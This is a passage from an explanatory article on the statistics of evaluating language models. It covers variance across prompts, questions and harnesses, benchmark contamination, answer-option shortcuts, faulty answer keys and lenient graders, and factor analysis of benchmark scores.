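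MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing tested three models on 200 of its questions, with four prompt wordings and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for 79.9% of the variance in the average score, and differences in how hard each question was for different models accounted for another 10.5%. Prompt wording accounted for 2.7%, with accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

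Messing had also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. The models then wrote longer answers, many of which the software cut off. Scoring those as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. That is reasonable, but this one decision determined whether prompts looked like a minor source of error or the main one. Evaluators should decide which prompts are acceptable before they see the scores.

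### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The large share for questions on MMLU matters only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider set of questions like them. The percentage of correct answers can estimate either, but the uncertainty is different.

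In the 500-question example, the average of the five runs estimates benchmark accuracy with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. It estimates generalized accuracy with a standard error of 1.8 points, which more runs would barely change because it comes from the choice of questions.

Keller and colleagues applied their methods to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then correctly say that its model did better on the test, but lack enough evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

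The best way to reduce the uncertainty depends on the task. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same table question repeatedly, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, and new questions would help more with the tables.

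Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU. Asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from adding more questions and then, when the questions ran out, adding different wordings of them.

### Changes of wording and software

Models may still be sensitive to wording even though Messing's figure for it is small. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in several popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos, spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant context, or had another model paraphrase the question. Human annotators and an AI judge checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the crucial information.

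Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging prompt change of each kind lowered accuracy by very different amounts. Word-level changes such as typos lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, by an average of 6.5 points, and paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. Adding characters such as quotation marks around the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, by 21.6 points. Among six open-weight models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

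Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's answers into a part due to the questions and a part due to changes in the prompt. Changes in the prompt accounted for about half of the variation for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because they ran each version only once, so any answer that would have changed on a plain rerun counted as sensitivity to the prompt. Some of the changes in ranking may also come from variation between runs, and some may be swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

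Romanou and colleagues measured whether individual answers switched between right and wrong, while Messing measured an average over 200 questions and three models, in which such switches partly cancel out. The types of change also differed, since Messing varied the wording of the instructions and did not add typos. Typos probably belong among the acceptable conditions if the developer claims that the model can reason about questions that ordinary people type, but probably not if the claim is about carefully edited exam papers.

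For agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, the surrounding software, or harness, matters too. It sets the agent's standing instructions, gives it tools and controls how it proceeds from one action to the next. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses at the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer work. The published error bars reflected only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Once Messing also allowed for differences between tasks and harnesses, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

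Agents also act on things that can change between runs, such as web pages and databases. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed cannot keep these the same. To separate the agent's own variation from changes in its surroundings, an evaluator has to record what the tools returned and play it back in later runs.

### When every answer has to be right

A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get simple questions right every time. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill, such as counting objects in a picture. The variants can have different answers, so they are partly new questions and not only new wordings.

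Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each prompt from 18 models and calculated the chance that four of the six, drawn without replacement, would all be correct. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 33% on this stricter measure, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. To pass a whole family of four prompts, a model has to answer each one correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in total.

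The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, with an average of 96.9%. Requiring four correct answers to the same prompt lowered the average only to 95.5%. Requiring all sixteen answers across a family to be correct lowered it to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of the drop therefore appeared only when the questions changed.

Much of that fall would occur even if the prompts were unrelated. A model with a 95.5% chance of passing each of four unrelated prompts has a 0.955^4, or 83%, chance of passing all four. The observed 85.8% is not far above this, so failing one prompt in a family does little to predict whether a model will fail the others. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence against a missing skill, since a model that could not count objects should fail all the counting prompts in a family.

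The failures were also partly systematic. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three variants produced only 11 wrong answers in total. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts. In a plain rerun, those failures would look perfectly consistent.

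The 85.8% comes from prompts that were kept only if at least one model had got them wrong during development, so it is not an estimate for simple questions in general. There is also no comparable human figure. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question once, and nobody attempted all sixteen answers in a family.

### Consistent across every condition and still wrong

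If a score holds up when an evaluator repeats the test across many prompts, questions and judges, step 3 is well supported for the range of conditions tested. The remaining steps still do not follow because, as with a retest, an influence present under every condition raises the reliability coefficient just as the capability does.

In Kishore's simulation, lasting differences between texts had a variance of 1.089 in the models' marks and 0.871 in the human marks. Kishore attributes part of the models' variance to a length bias. If all the extra variance came from that bias, removing it would make the marks fairer but lower the reliability coefficient for a single rating from 0.74 to 0.69. Adding more judges may not expose this bias, since models trained on overlapping data can share the same faults.

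A benchmark's questions can also leave out part of what it is supposed to cover. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark without any coded hate speech. Its scores could be precise and agree across judges, prompts and new questions of the same kind, yet a model that misses coded hate speech could still do well. Finding that gap requires comparing the questions with a description of toxicity that does not come from the benchmark.

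## Errors that repeat: leaked items, shortcuts and answer formats

Step 4 of the developer's argument is that the 80% is not an artefact. Suppose it partly is, because the model saw some of the benchmark's questions during training and would otherwise have scored 70%. Its score on any one run is then

score = C + B + E

where C is the 70% it would get without the leak, B is the bias of 10 points, and E is random error. C and B together make up the true score, so averaging over n runs shrinks only E:

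typical distance between the average and C = √(B² + σ²/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the random error, about 0.3 points in the example. After five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 points either side of 80%. After fifty runs, it extends only about 0.1 points. The average is still 10 points above C, so the extra runs only make the developer more confident in an inflated figure.

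To estimate B, evaluators need the kind of experiment required in step 4, which compares scores with and without the suspected influence. Repeated runs help in this experiment because they make both scores more precise.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are public. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever came next in each text. If the training text includes a test question followed by its answer, which researchers call contamination, the model becomes more likely to produce that answer when given the question. The weights don't change between test runs, so the model has the same advantage every time.

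A memorized answer raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. If the memorized questions are as hard as the rest, a model that would have scored 70% without memorization needs to have memorized about a third of the answers to reach 80%.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large web corpus that developers use for training and classed 27.7% of MMLU entries as contaminated. But *LeakScale* (2026) points out that a question can appear in the training data without changing the model's behaviour. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers added benchmark answers to a model's training data, some 144 times each. The effect on accuracy grew with the number of repetitions but could fade as training continued.

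*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the inflation directly. Researchers further trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on about 13,700 examples, made up of 10,000 clean ones and three copies of six whole benchmarks. Average accuracy on those benchmarks was 42.5% for the clean version and 53.3% for the contaminated one. The gain ranged from zero on one mathematics competition to 18 points on another. Three copies of every question is probably more exposure than most accidental leaks involve, so the average gain of 10.8 points is not an estimate of the usual effect.

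Other experiments change the questions instead of the model. *MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models' reasoning about documents in which real entities had been replaced with fictitious ones. All nine did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer, but when the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names alone would probably have lowered scores on both kinds of question, so the models seem to have relied partly on what they remembered about the real entities.

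Memory can also lower a score. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions with different answers. The models also completed each original riddle from its opening words, as a test of recall. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76.

Contamination can occur without leaked text. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that developers who keep choosing the training methods that score best on a popular benchmark gradually fit their models to it, even if they act in good faith.

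### Clues in the answer options

If the correct option in a multiple-choice question differs from the others in style or subject, a model can pick it without the skill the question is supposed to test. The options are the same on every run, so the same clue is there each time.

Evaluators can look for such clues by withholding the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone and tested it on items not used in training. It scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question (25% by chance), and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten (10% by chance). If the model recognised some correct options and guessed the rest at random, it recognised about 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options,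 which seems to have made the correct ones easier to spot.

These figures show how much the options reveal about the correct answer, but they don't show how much an ordinary model's score depends on those clues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also see the question may not use the clues at all.

Answering correctly without seeing the question can also reflect the knowledge a benchmark is meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It could also work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which takes some of the intended knowledge. To tell these cases apart, *BenchMarker* asks models to guess the missing question and has an AI judge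 compare the guess with the real one.

Newer models reason at length before answering, which might make them better at exploiting clues in the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports results for 12 models across 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 combinations when models saw the whole question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Most of the benefit of reasoning when models see the whole item therefore probably comes from using the question itself.

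### Choosing an answer and producing one

Even without clues, multiple-choice questions are easier than open-ended ones. A model that can answer 73% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest scores about 80% on average. At temperature zero, its lucky guesses are the same on almost every run.

The options also let models check their answers. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually work out an answer first and, if it matches none of the options, try again or check the options one by one. They removed the options from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and kept only the questions that human annotators considered specific enough to have a single answer. Accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored about 60%.

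The multiple-choice format can also hide a weakness. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice. A clinician confirmed that the substitution worked for 68 questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, dropped the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped the most, from 55 to 29.

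Bedi and colleagues see these drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But besides removing a familiar answer, the alteration requires the model to reject every other option, and the model may have learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) made the same change to MMLU, and the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%. Random guessing would have given about 25%, so the model must often have avoided the new option, not just failed to work out the answer.

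Sánchez Salido and colleagues also altered an unpublished Spanish university entrance exam. Models lost an average of 50% of their accuracy on it, compared with 57% on MMLU, so leaked questions cannot explain most of the drop.

Some much newer models still avoid "None of the above." *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) covers 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which had no correct diagnosis among the original options. When researchers added "None of the above" to every case, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 4 of the 18, and GPT-6 Sol without reasoning chose it in none. Laya chose it in 9 of the 18, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was correct. An evaluator who looked only at the 18 cases would have mistaken Laya's indiscriminate use of the option for skill.

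### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong for 10 of 500 questions, a model that answers every question correctly gets 98% on every run. A model that saw the key during training can get 100%. Errors in the key matter most for the best models, because they may account for most of the points those models still lose.

Software benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Engineers examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working code because they required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

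If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining failures provided little evidence of how well models could program.

Contamination pushed scores on the same benchmark the other way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

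OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of correcting the tests and rescoring the models. The audit therefore shows how common the faults were among the tasks that were difficult for o3, but not how many points each model lost because of them.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, insufficient checking was the fault human reviewers chose most often, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. On such tasks, a model that submits the same incomplete fix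 on every run passes every time.

AI judges can be too lenient as well. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 mark another model's answers to hard mathematics problems, first without the correct answers and then with them. Its agreement with a reliable rule-based marker rose from 0.72 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two strong judges marked science and general knowledge questions without the correct answers, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong responses. These errors mostly raise the score, so they do not cancel out over many questions.

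Evaluators can turn some of these biases into random error. *Reliability* recommends randomising the order of the answers when a judge compares two and favours whichever comes first, so that the preference helps each model about equally often and averages out. Randomising the order does not average out a preference for long answers, like the one in Kishore's simulation, because an answer's length does not depend on its position.

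### Harder questions or lucky results

A lower score on altered questions does not prove that the original score was too high, because the altered questions may be harder or the difference may be due to chance. Both problems affect one of the best-known experiments of this kind.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models and found consistent drops in scores, which they took as evidence that the models did not really reason.

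Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, so they provide much less information than 5,000 unrelated questions would. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. After a correction for the size of the numbers, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight. (A drop that is not significant may still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to reveal small effects reliably.)

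Evaluators should account for chance by comparing each altered question with its original, treating all variants of one problem as a single group, and reporting a confidence interval for the drop in scores. To account for differences in difficulty, they also need test-takers whom the suspected influence cannot have affected.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared results on GSM8K with results on 1,205 new problems written in the same style. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, and two language models from before GSM8K's publication, which could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets. Greater difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why other models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no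 drop. Phi-2, a small model, fell by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination had inflated its score but did not account for all of it.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used altered GSM8K problems as a control, which does not require other test-takers. The altered problems kept the original wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators, which changed the solutions. A method for detecting memorised text flagged between 21% and 78% of the original problems in four small models, but none of the altered ones. The style and wording of the problems cannot explain this difference.

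Evaluators also have to check that an alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added supposedly irrelevant statements to some problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 version of this test with 945 problems and three models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy again fell sharply. An AI auditor then removed every problem in which a sensible reader might have used the extra statement, such as a second price for the same item. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero, though a sample this small could miss a real drop of a few points.

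Other results for newer models are mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 original problems and finds that rewording and reformatting have little effect on the stronger models. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every recent model it covers did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but part of that drop may again come from the larger numbers.

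### Whether small errors change the ranking

Someone who only wants to know which model is best may not mind a bias that raises every score equally, since the ranking stays the same.

The size of the bias differs between models. Two of the models Bedi and colleagues tested each got 63 of the 68 original questions right, but one got 57 of the altered questions right and the other got 40. In the experiment with planted benchmark questions, the contaminated model scored 44.5% on a set of mathematics problems. Another version of the same model scored 37.5% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, almost 90 times as much additional training data. Chandak and colleagues found statistically significant changes in the ranking of 17 models when they replaced multiple choice with free answers.

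Such differences matter most when models' scores are close. A bias that favours one model by 2 points hardly affects a comparison with a model 15 points behind, but it puts the favoured model ahead of one that is actually 1 point better. A ranking of many models can therefore stay almost the same overall while the order at the top is wrong.

To find out, evaluators should give both versions of the benchmark to every model in the comparison and calculate

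difference in bias = (A's original score − A's altered score) − (B's original score − B's altered score)

A drop can be significant for model A and non-significant for model B even when the two drops are almost the same size, so this pattern does not show that the bias differs. If each drop has a standard error of 3 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. Evaluators could then miss a difference of 5 points, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

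## Whether the scores reflect one attribute: factor structure

Step 5 of the developer's argument is that differences between models' benchmark scores reflect one attribute. A single score can combine unrelated abilities, as with the two models that both scored 80% although one was better at arithmetic and the other at logic puzzles. Researchers study correlations between questions or tests across many models to find out how many attributes the scores reflect.

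### The one-factor model

Factor analysis began with the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He suggested that every test draws on one general ability, plus something specific to that test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models, with benchmark tasks in place of the mental tests and models in place of the people.

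If every score is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the one-factor model is

score on test j = λⱼ × F + Uⱼ

F is the factor, an unobserved quantity with one value for each language model. The loading, λⱼ, is the correlation between test j and the factor. Uⱼ is everything else that affects the score on test j, and it is assumed to be unrelated to F and to the U of every other test. Two tests then share only the factor, so their correlation is the product of their loadings.

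Suppose four benchmarks, A to D, have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between A and B is the product of their loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the other five correlations are calculated the same way.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C | | | 0.42 |

Four loadings must account for six correlations, so the model can turn out to be wrong. If one factor is enough, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 must be equal, and they all come to 0.3024. If the correlation between C and D were 0.70 instead, no set of four loadings would reproduce the table, and some of the benchmarks would have to share something besides the factor. Real correlations never match exactly, so researchers measure how close the fit is, often with the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). It is zero for a perfect fit, and many researchers accept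 values below 0.08.

U contains both random error and skills or quirks specific to one test, and only the random error changes between runs. The factor accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in benchmark D. If random error accounts for 4%, the other 60% is specific to D and recurs in every run. D then has a retest reliability of 0.96, even though most of the variance between models' scores on it does not come from the factor.

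### Principal components and internal consistency

Many AI studies report a principal component instead of a factor. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Kearns explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this method treats all variation as shared, including variation from errors or from skills specific to one benchmark. For the four benchmarks above, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance and the factor for 57.5%. The component accounts for more because it includes some of U.

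Any set of scores has a first principal component, even if the tests have nothing in common. With four unrelated tests, it accounts for at least 25% of the variance, and considerably more by chance when there are few models. Researchers often check whether a component is larger than chance would produce by using parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random data of the same size. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance with five tests and 51% with forty.

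Internal consistency is even weaker evidence. KR-20, the coefficient that Zhu calculated for AI judges, rises when the questions in a test correlate more strongly with one another, but also when there are more of them. Suppose any two of the 250 arithmetic questions in the example benchmark correlate at 0.1, as do any two of the 250 logic puzzles, but no arithmetic question correlates with any puzzle. If all the questions are equally hard, KR-20 is 0.96. A developer could easily mistake this for proof that the benchmark measures one thing, even though it measures two unrelated things equally.

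### One cause or many

Even a factor model that fits the scores perfectly does not establish what the factor is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical regularity, from general intelligence as a single thing that causes it. Under several theories, the regularity exists but has no single cause.

The oldest is the sampling theory that Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, put forward in 1916. Suppose there are 10,000 small, unrelated elements of ability, such as knowing a fact or being able to carry a digit. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a model's score depends on how many of those it has. Benchmark A uses 81% of the elements and benchmark B uses 64%, so on average they have 5,184 elements in common. Their correlation is

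5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72

In general, the correlation between two benchmarks is the square root of the product of their shares. If benchmark C uses 49% of the elements and D uses 36%, the other correlations are 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, which match the table. Measures of fit depend only on the correlations, so one general ability and 10,000 small ones fit equally well. In Thomson's version, the factor is only the number of elements a model has.

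Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, for example. In a simple case with two abilities, once growth has levelled off,

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels that the abilities would have reached separately, and m is how much each gains from the other. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the final abilities is 2m / (1 + m²), which is 0.55 when m is 0.3, even though the abilities have no common cause. Something similar might happen in a language model if learning to program also makes it better at logic.

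These explanations have different consequences for training. If a single ability governs all four benchmarks, improving it raises every score. If there are thousands of separate elements, a developer can train a model on the ones that benchmark A uses and improve the others only where they overlap. Correlations between finished models cannot settle which is true. (Whether a factor has to be a real cause at all is a separate question.)

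### Results for language models

Researchers have repeatedly found one dominant dimension in benchmark scores. In a 2024 study, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard, after removing redundant ones from an initial 3,862. They first tried to fit the abilities in the leading theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The factor model that did fit had a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. Krakauer notes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe what the tests captured as achievement rather than intelligence.

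*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

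| Analysis | Models | Tests | Largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor: 66% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor: 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Component: 90% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor: 72% of the variance that the factors explain |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Krakauer's is for a component derived from only five tests, which makes it larger, and Kearns's excludes the variance specific to each task. Both are still high compared with human mental tests, where the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

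A large first dimension does not rule out others. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first component accounts for almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components are larger than random data would produce. An earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, which they called language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. The three-factor solution fit poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.26, probably in part because the study had so few models.

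A one-factor model can also fit poorly even when its loadings are high. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted one factor to the scores of 3,792 models on six benchmarks. The loadings ranged from 0.65 to almost 1, but the RMSEA was 0.304, nearly four times the usual limit. One reason was that scores on MMLU and GSM8K were more closely related than the single factor predicted, presumably because both include mathematics.

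On a newer version of the leaderboard, with 1,543 models and six different benchmarks, Federiakin got an acceptable fit by adding correlations between pairs of benchmarks one at a time, wherever they would help most. This procedure nearly always improves the fit to the data used, and each added correlation implies that the two benchmarks share something besides the general factor. The reliability of the factor scores was only 0.579. Correcting the scores for guessing raised it to 0.789, which Federiakin still considers too low for high-stakes decisions. A set of benchmarks can therefore fit a one-factor model and still measure the factor imprecisely.

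### A single index of capability

Epoch AI, a research group, relies on the general pattern to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its general capability rises. A statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and the steepness of its curve, together with the models' positions on the scale. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the curves overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

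The case for one scale is that benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was between 0.68 and 0.79 whether or not the two benchmarks were in the same category, such as mathematics or coding. But a model that is excellent in one field can get a low index. Adding models or benchmarks can also change the index of older models whose benchmark scores have not changed.

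Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. The first component accounts for about half of the variance in the data behind the index. The second component, which is borderline by parallel analysis, weights tasks in which a model operates a computer positively, and vision and very hard mathematics negatively. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI.

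Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that do everything, so developers invest in improving all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

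### Release date

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. This alone makes benchmark scores correlate, just as reading and running speed correlate in a group of children aged four to fourteen. Krakauer found that release date accounted for a share of the variance in scores that ranged from 47% on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond. Two benchmarks with those figures would have a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, even if their scores had nothing in common except rising over time.

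To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive. Release date therefore accounts for only part of the general factor, at least among these 19 models. This adjustment does not remove differences between large and small models released in the same month.

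Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from April to September 2024, and 64% among four released after that. The last figure provides almost no evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the seven models' scores to remove any relationship between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and such results are more likely by chance with only four models. Krakauer accepts that the latest period has too few data to test.

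The drop from 92% to 80% could also arise because the models differ less in general ability. Suppose four benchmarks all have loadings of 0.9, so that the first component accounts for 86% of the variance. If the models differed half as much in general ability and everything else stayed the same, the correlations would fall from 0.81 to 0.52 and the first component would fall to 64%, even though no model had specialised in anything. Models from a single period, several of them close to the maximum on older benchmarks, could easily have such a narrow range of ability.

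Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component from all 19 models' scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that strengths in some areas come at the expense of others, but the method produces negative correlations by itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, as these do, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so the average correlation must be close to −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a correlation of 0.53. These pairs may share something beyond general ability, though the estimates come from few models and from the small part of the variance that was left.

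### Model size

Language models also differ enormously in size, measured by their number of weights, or parameters. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so Kearns argues that researchers using factor analysis can mistake size for a capability. In the BIG-Bench Hard data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. In an ordinary factor analysis, 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on one dominant factor, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

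Kearns's remedy is a "structured capabilities model", which includes size explicitly:

capability = w × log(size) + whatever size does not explain

Each task score then depends on several such capabilities along an S-shaped curve, with its own allowance for error. Two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance, and a third with 14% replaced the dominant factor. Kearns describes the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third as keeping track of many steps.

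Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curves but without size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the explained variance. The change from one dominant factor to two large ones therefore came with the curves, not with the inclusion of size, which is evidence against Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. The percentages also depend on how researchers divide the shared variance among the factors. In an exploratory analysis, they can rotate the factors, which changes all the loadings without changing the fit, so neither 72% nor 41% depends on the language models alone.

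The thesis also tests how well the structured model predicts scores. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the highest fifth of scores on the missing task from the pattern in the lower four-fifths. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, which make no allowance for task-specific errors, and 3.56 for model size alone. It did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each method were equally likely to win on any task, it would do at least that well about 18% of the time. One task, about working out when someone could have been somewhere, accounts for 70% of the average improvement. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), so the remedy is plausible but unproven.

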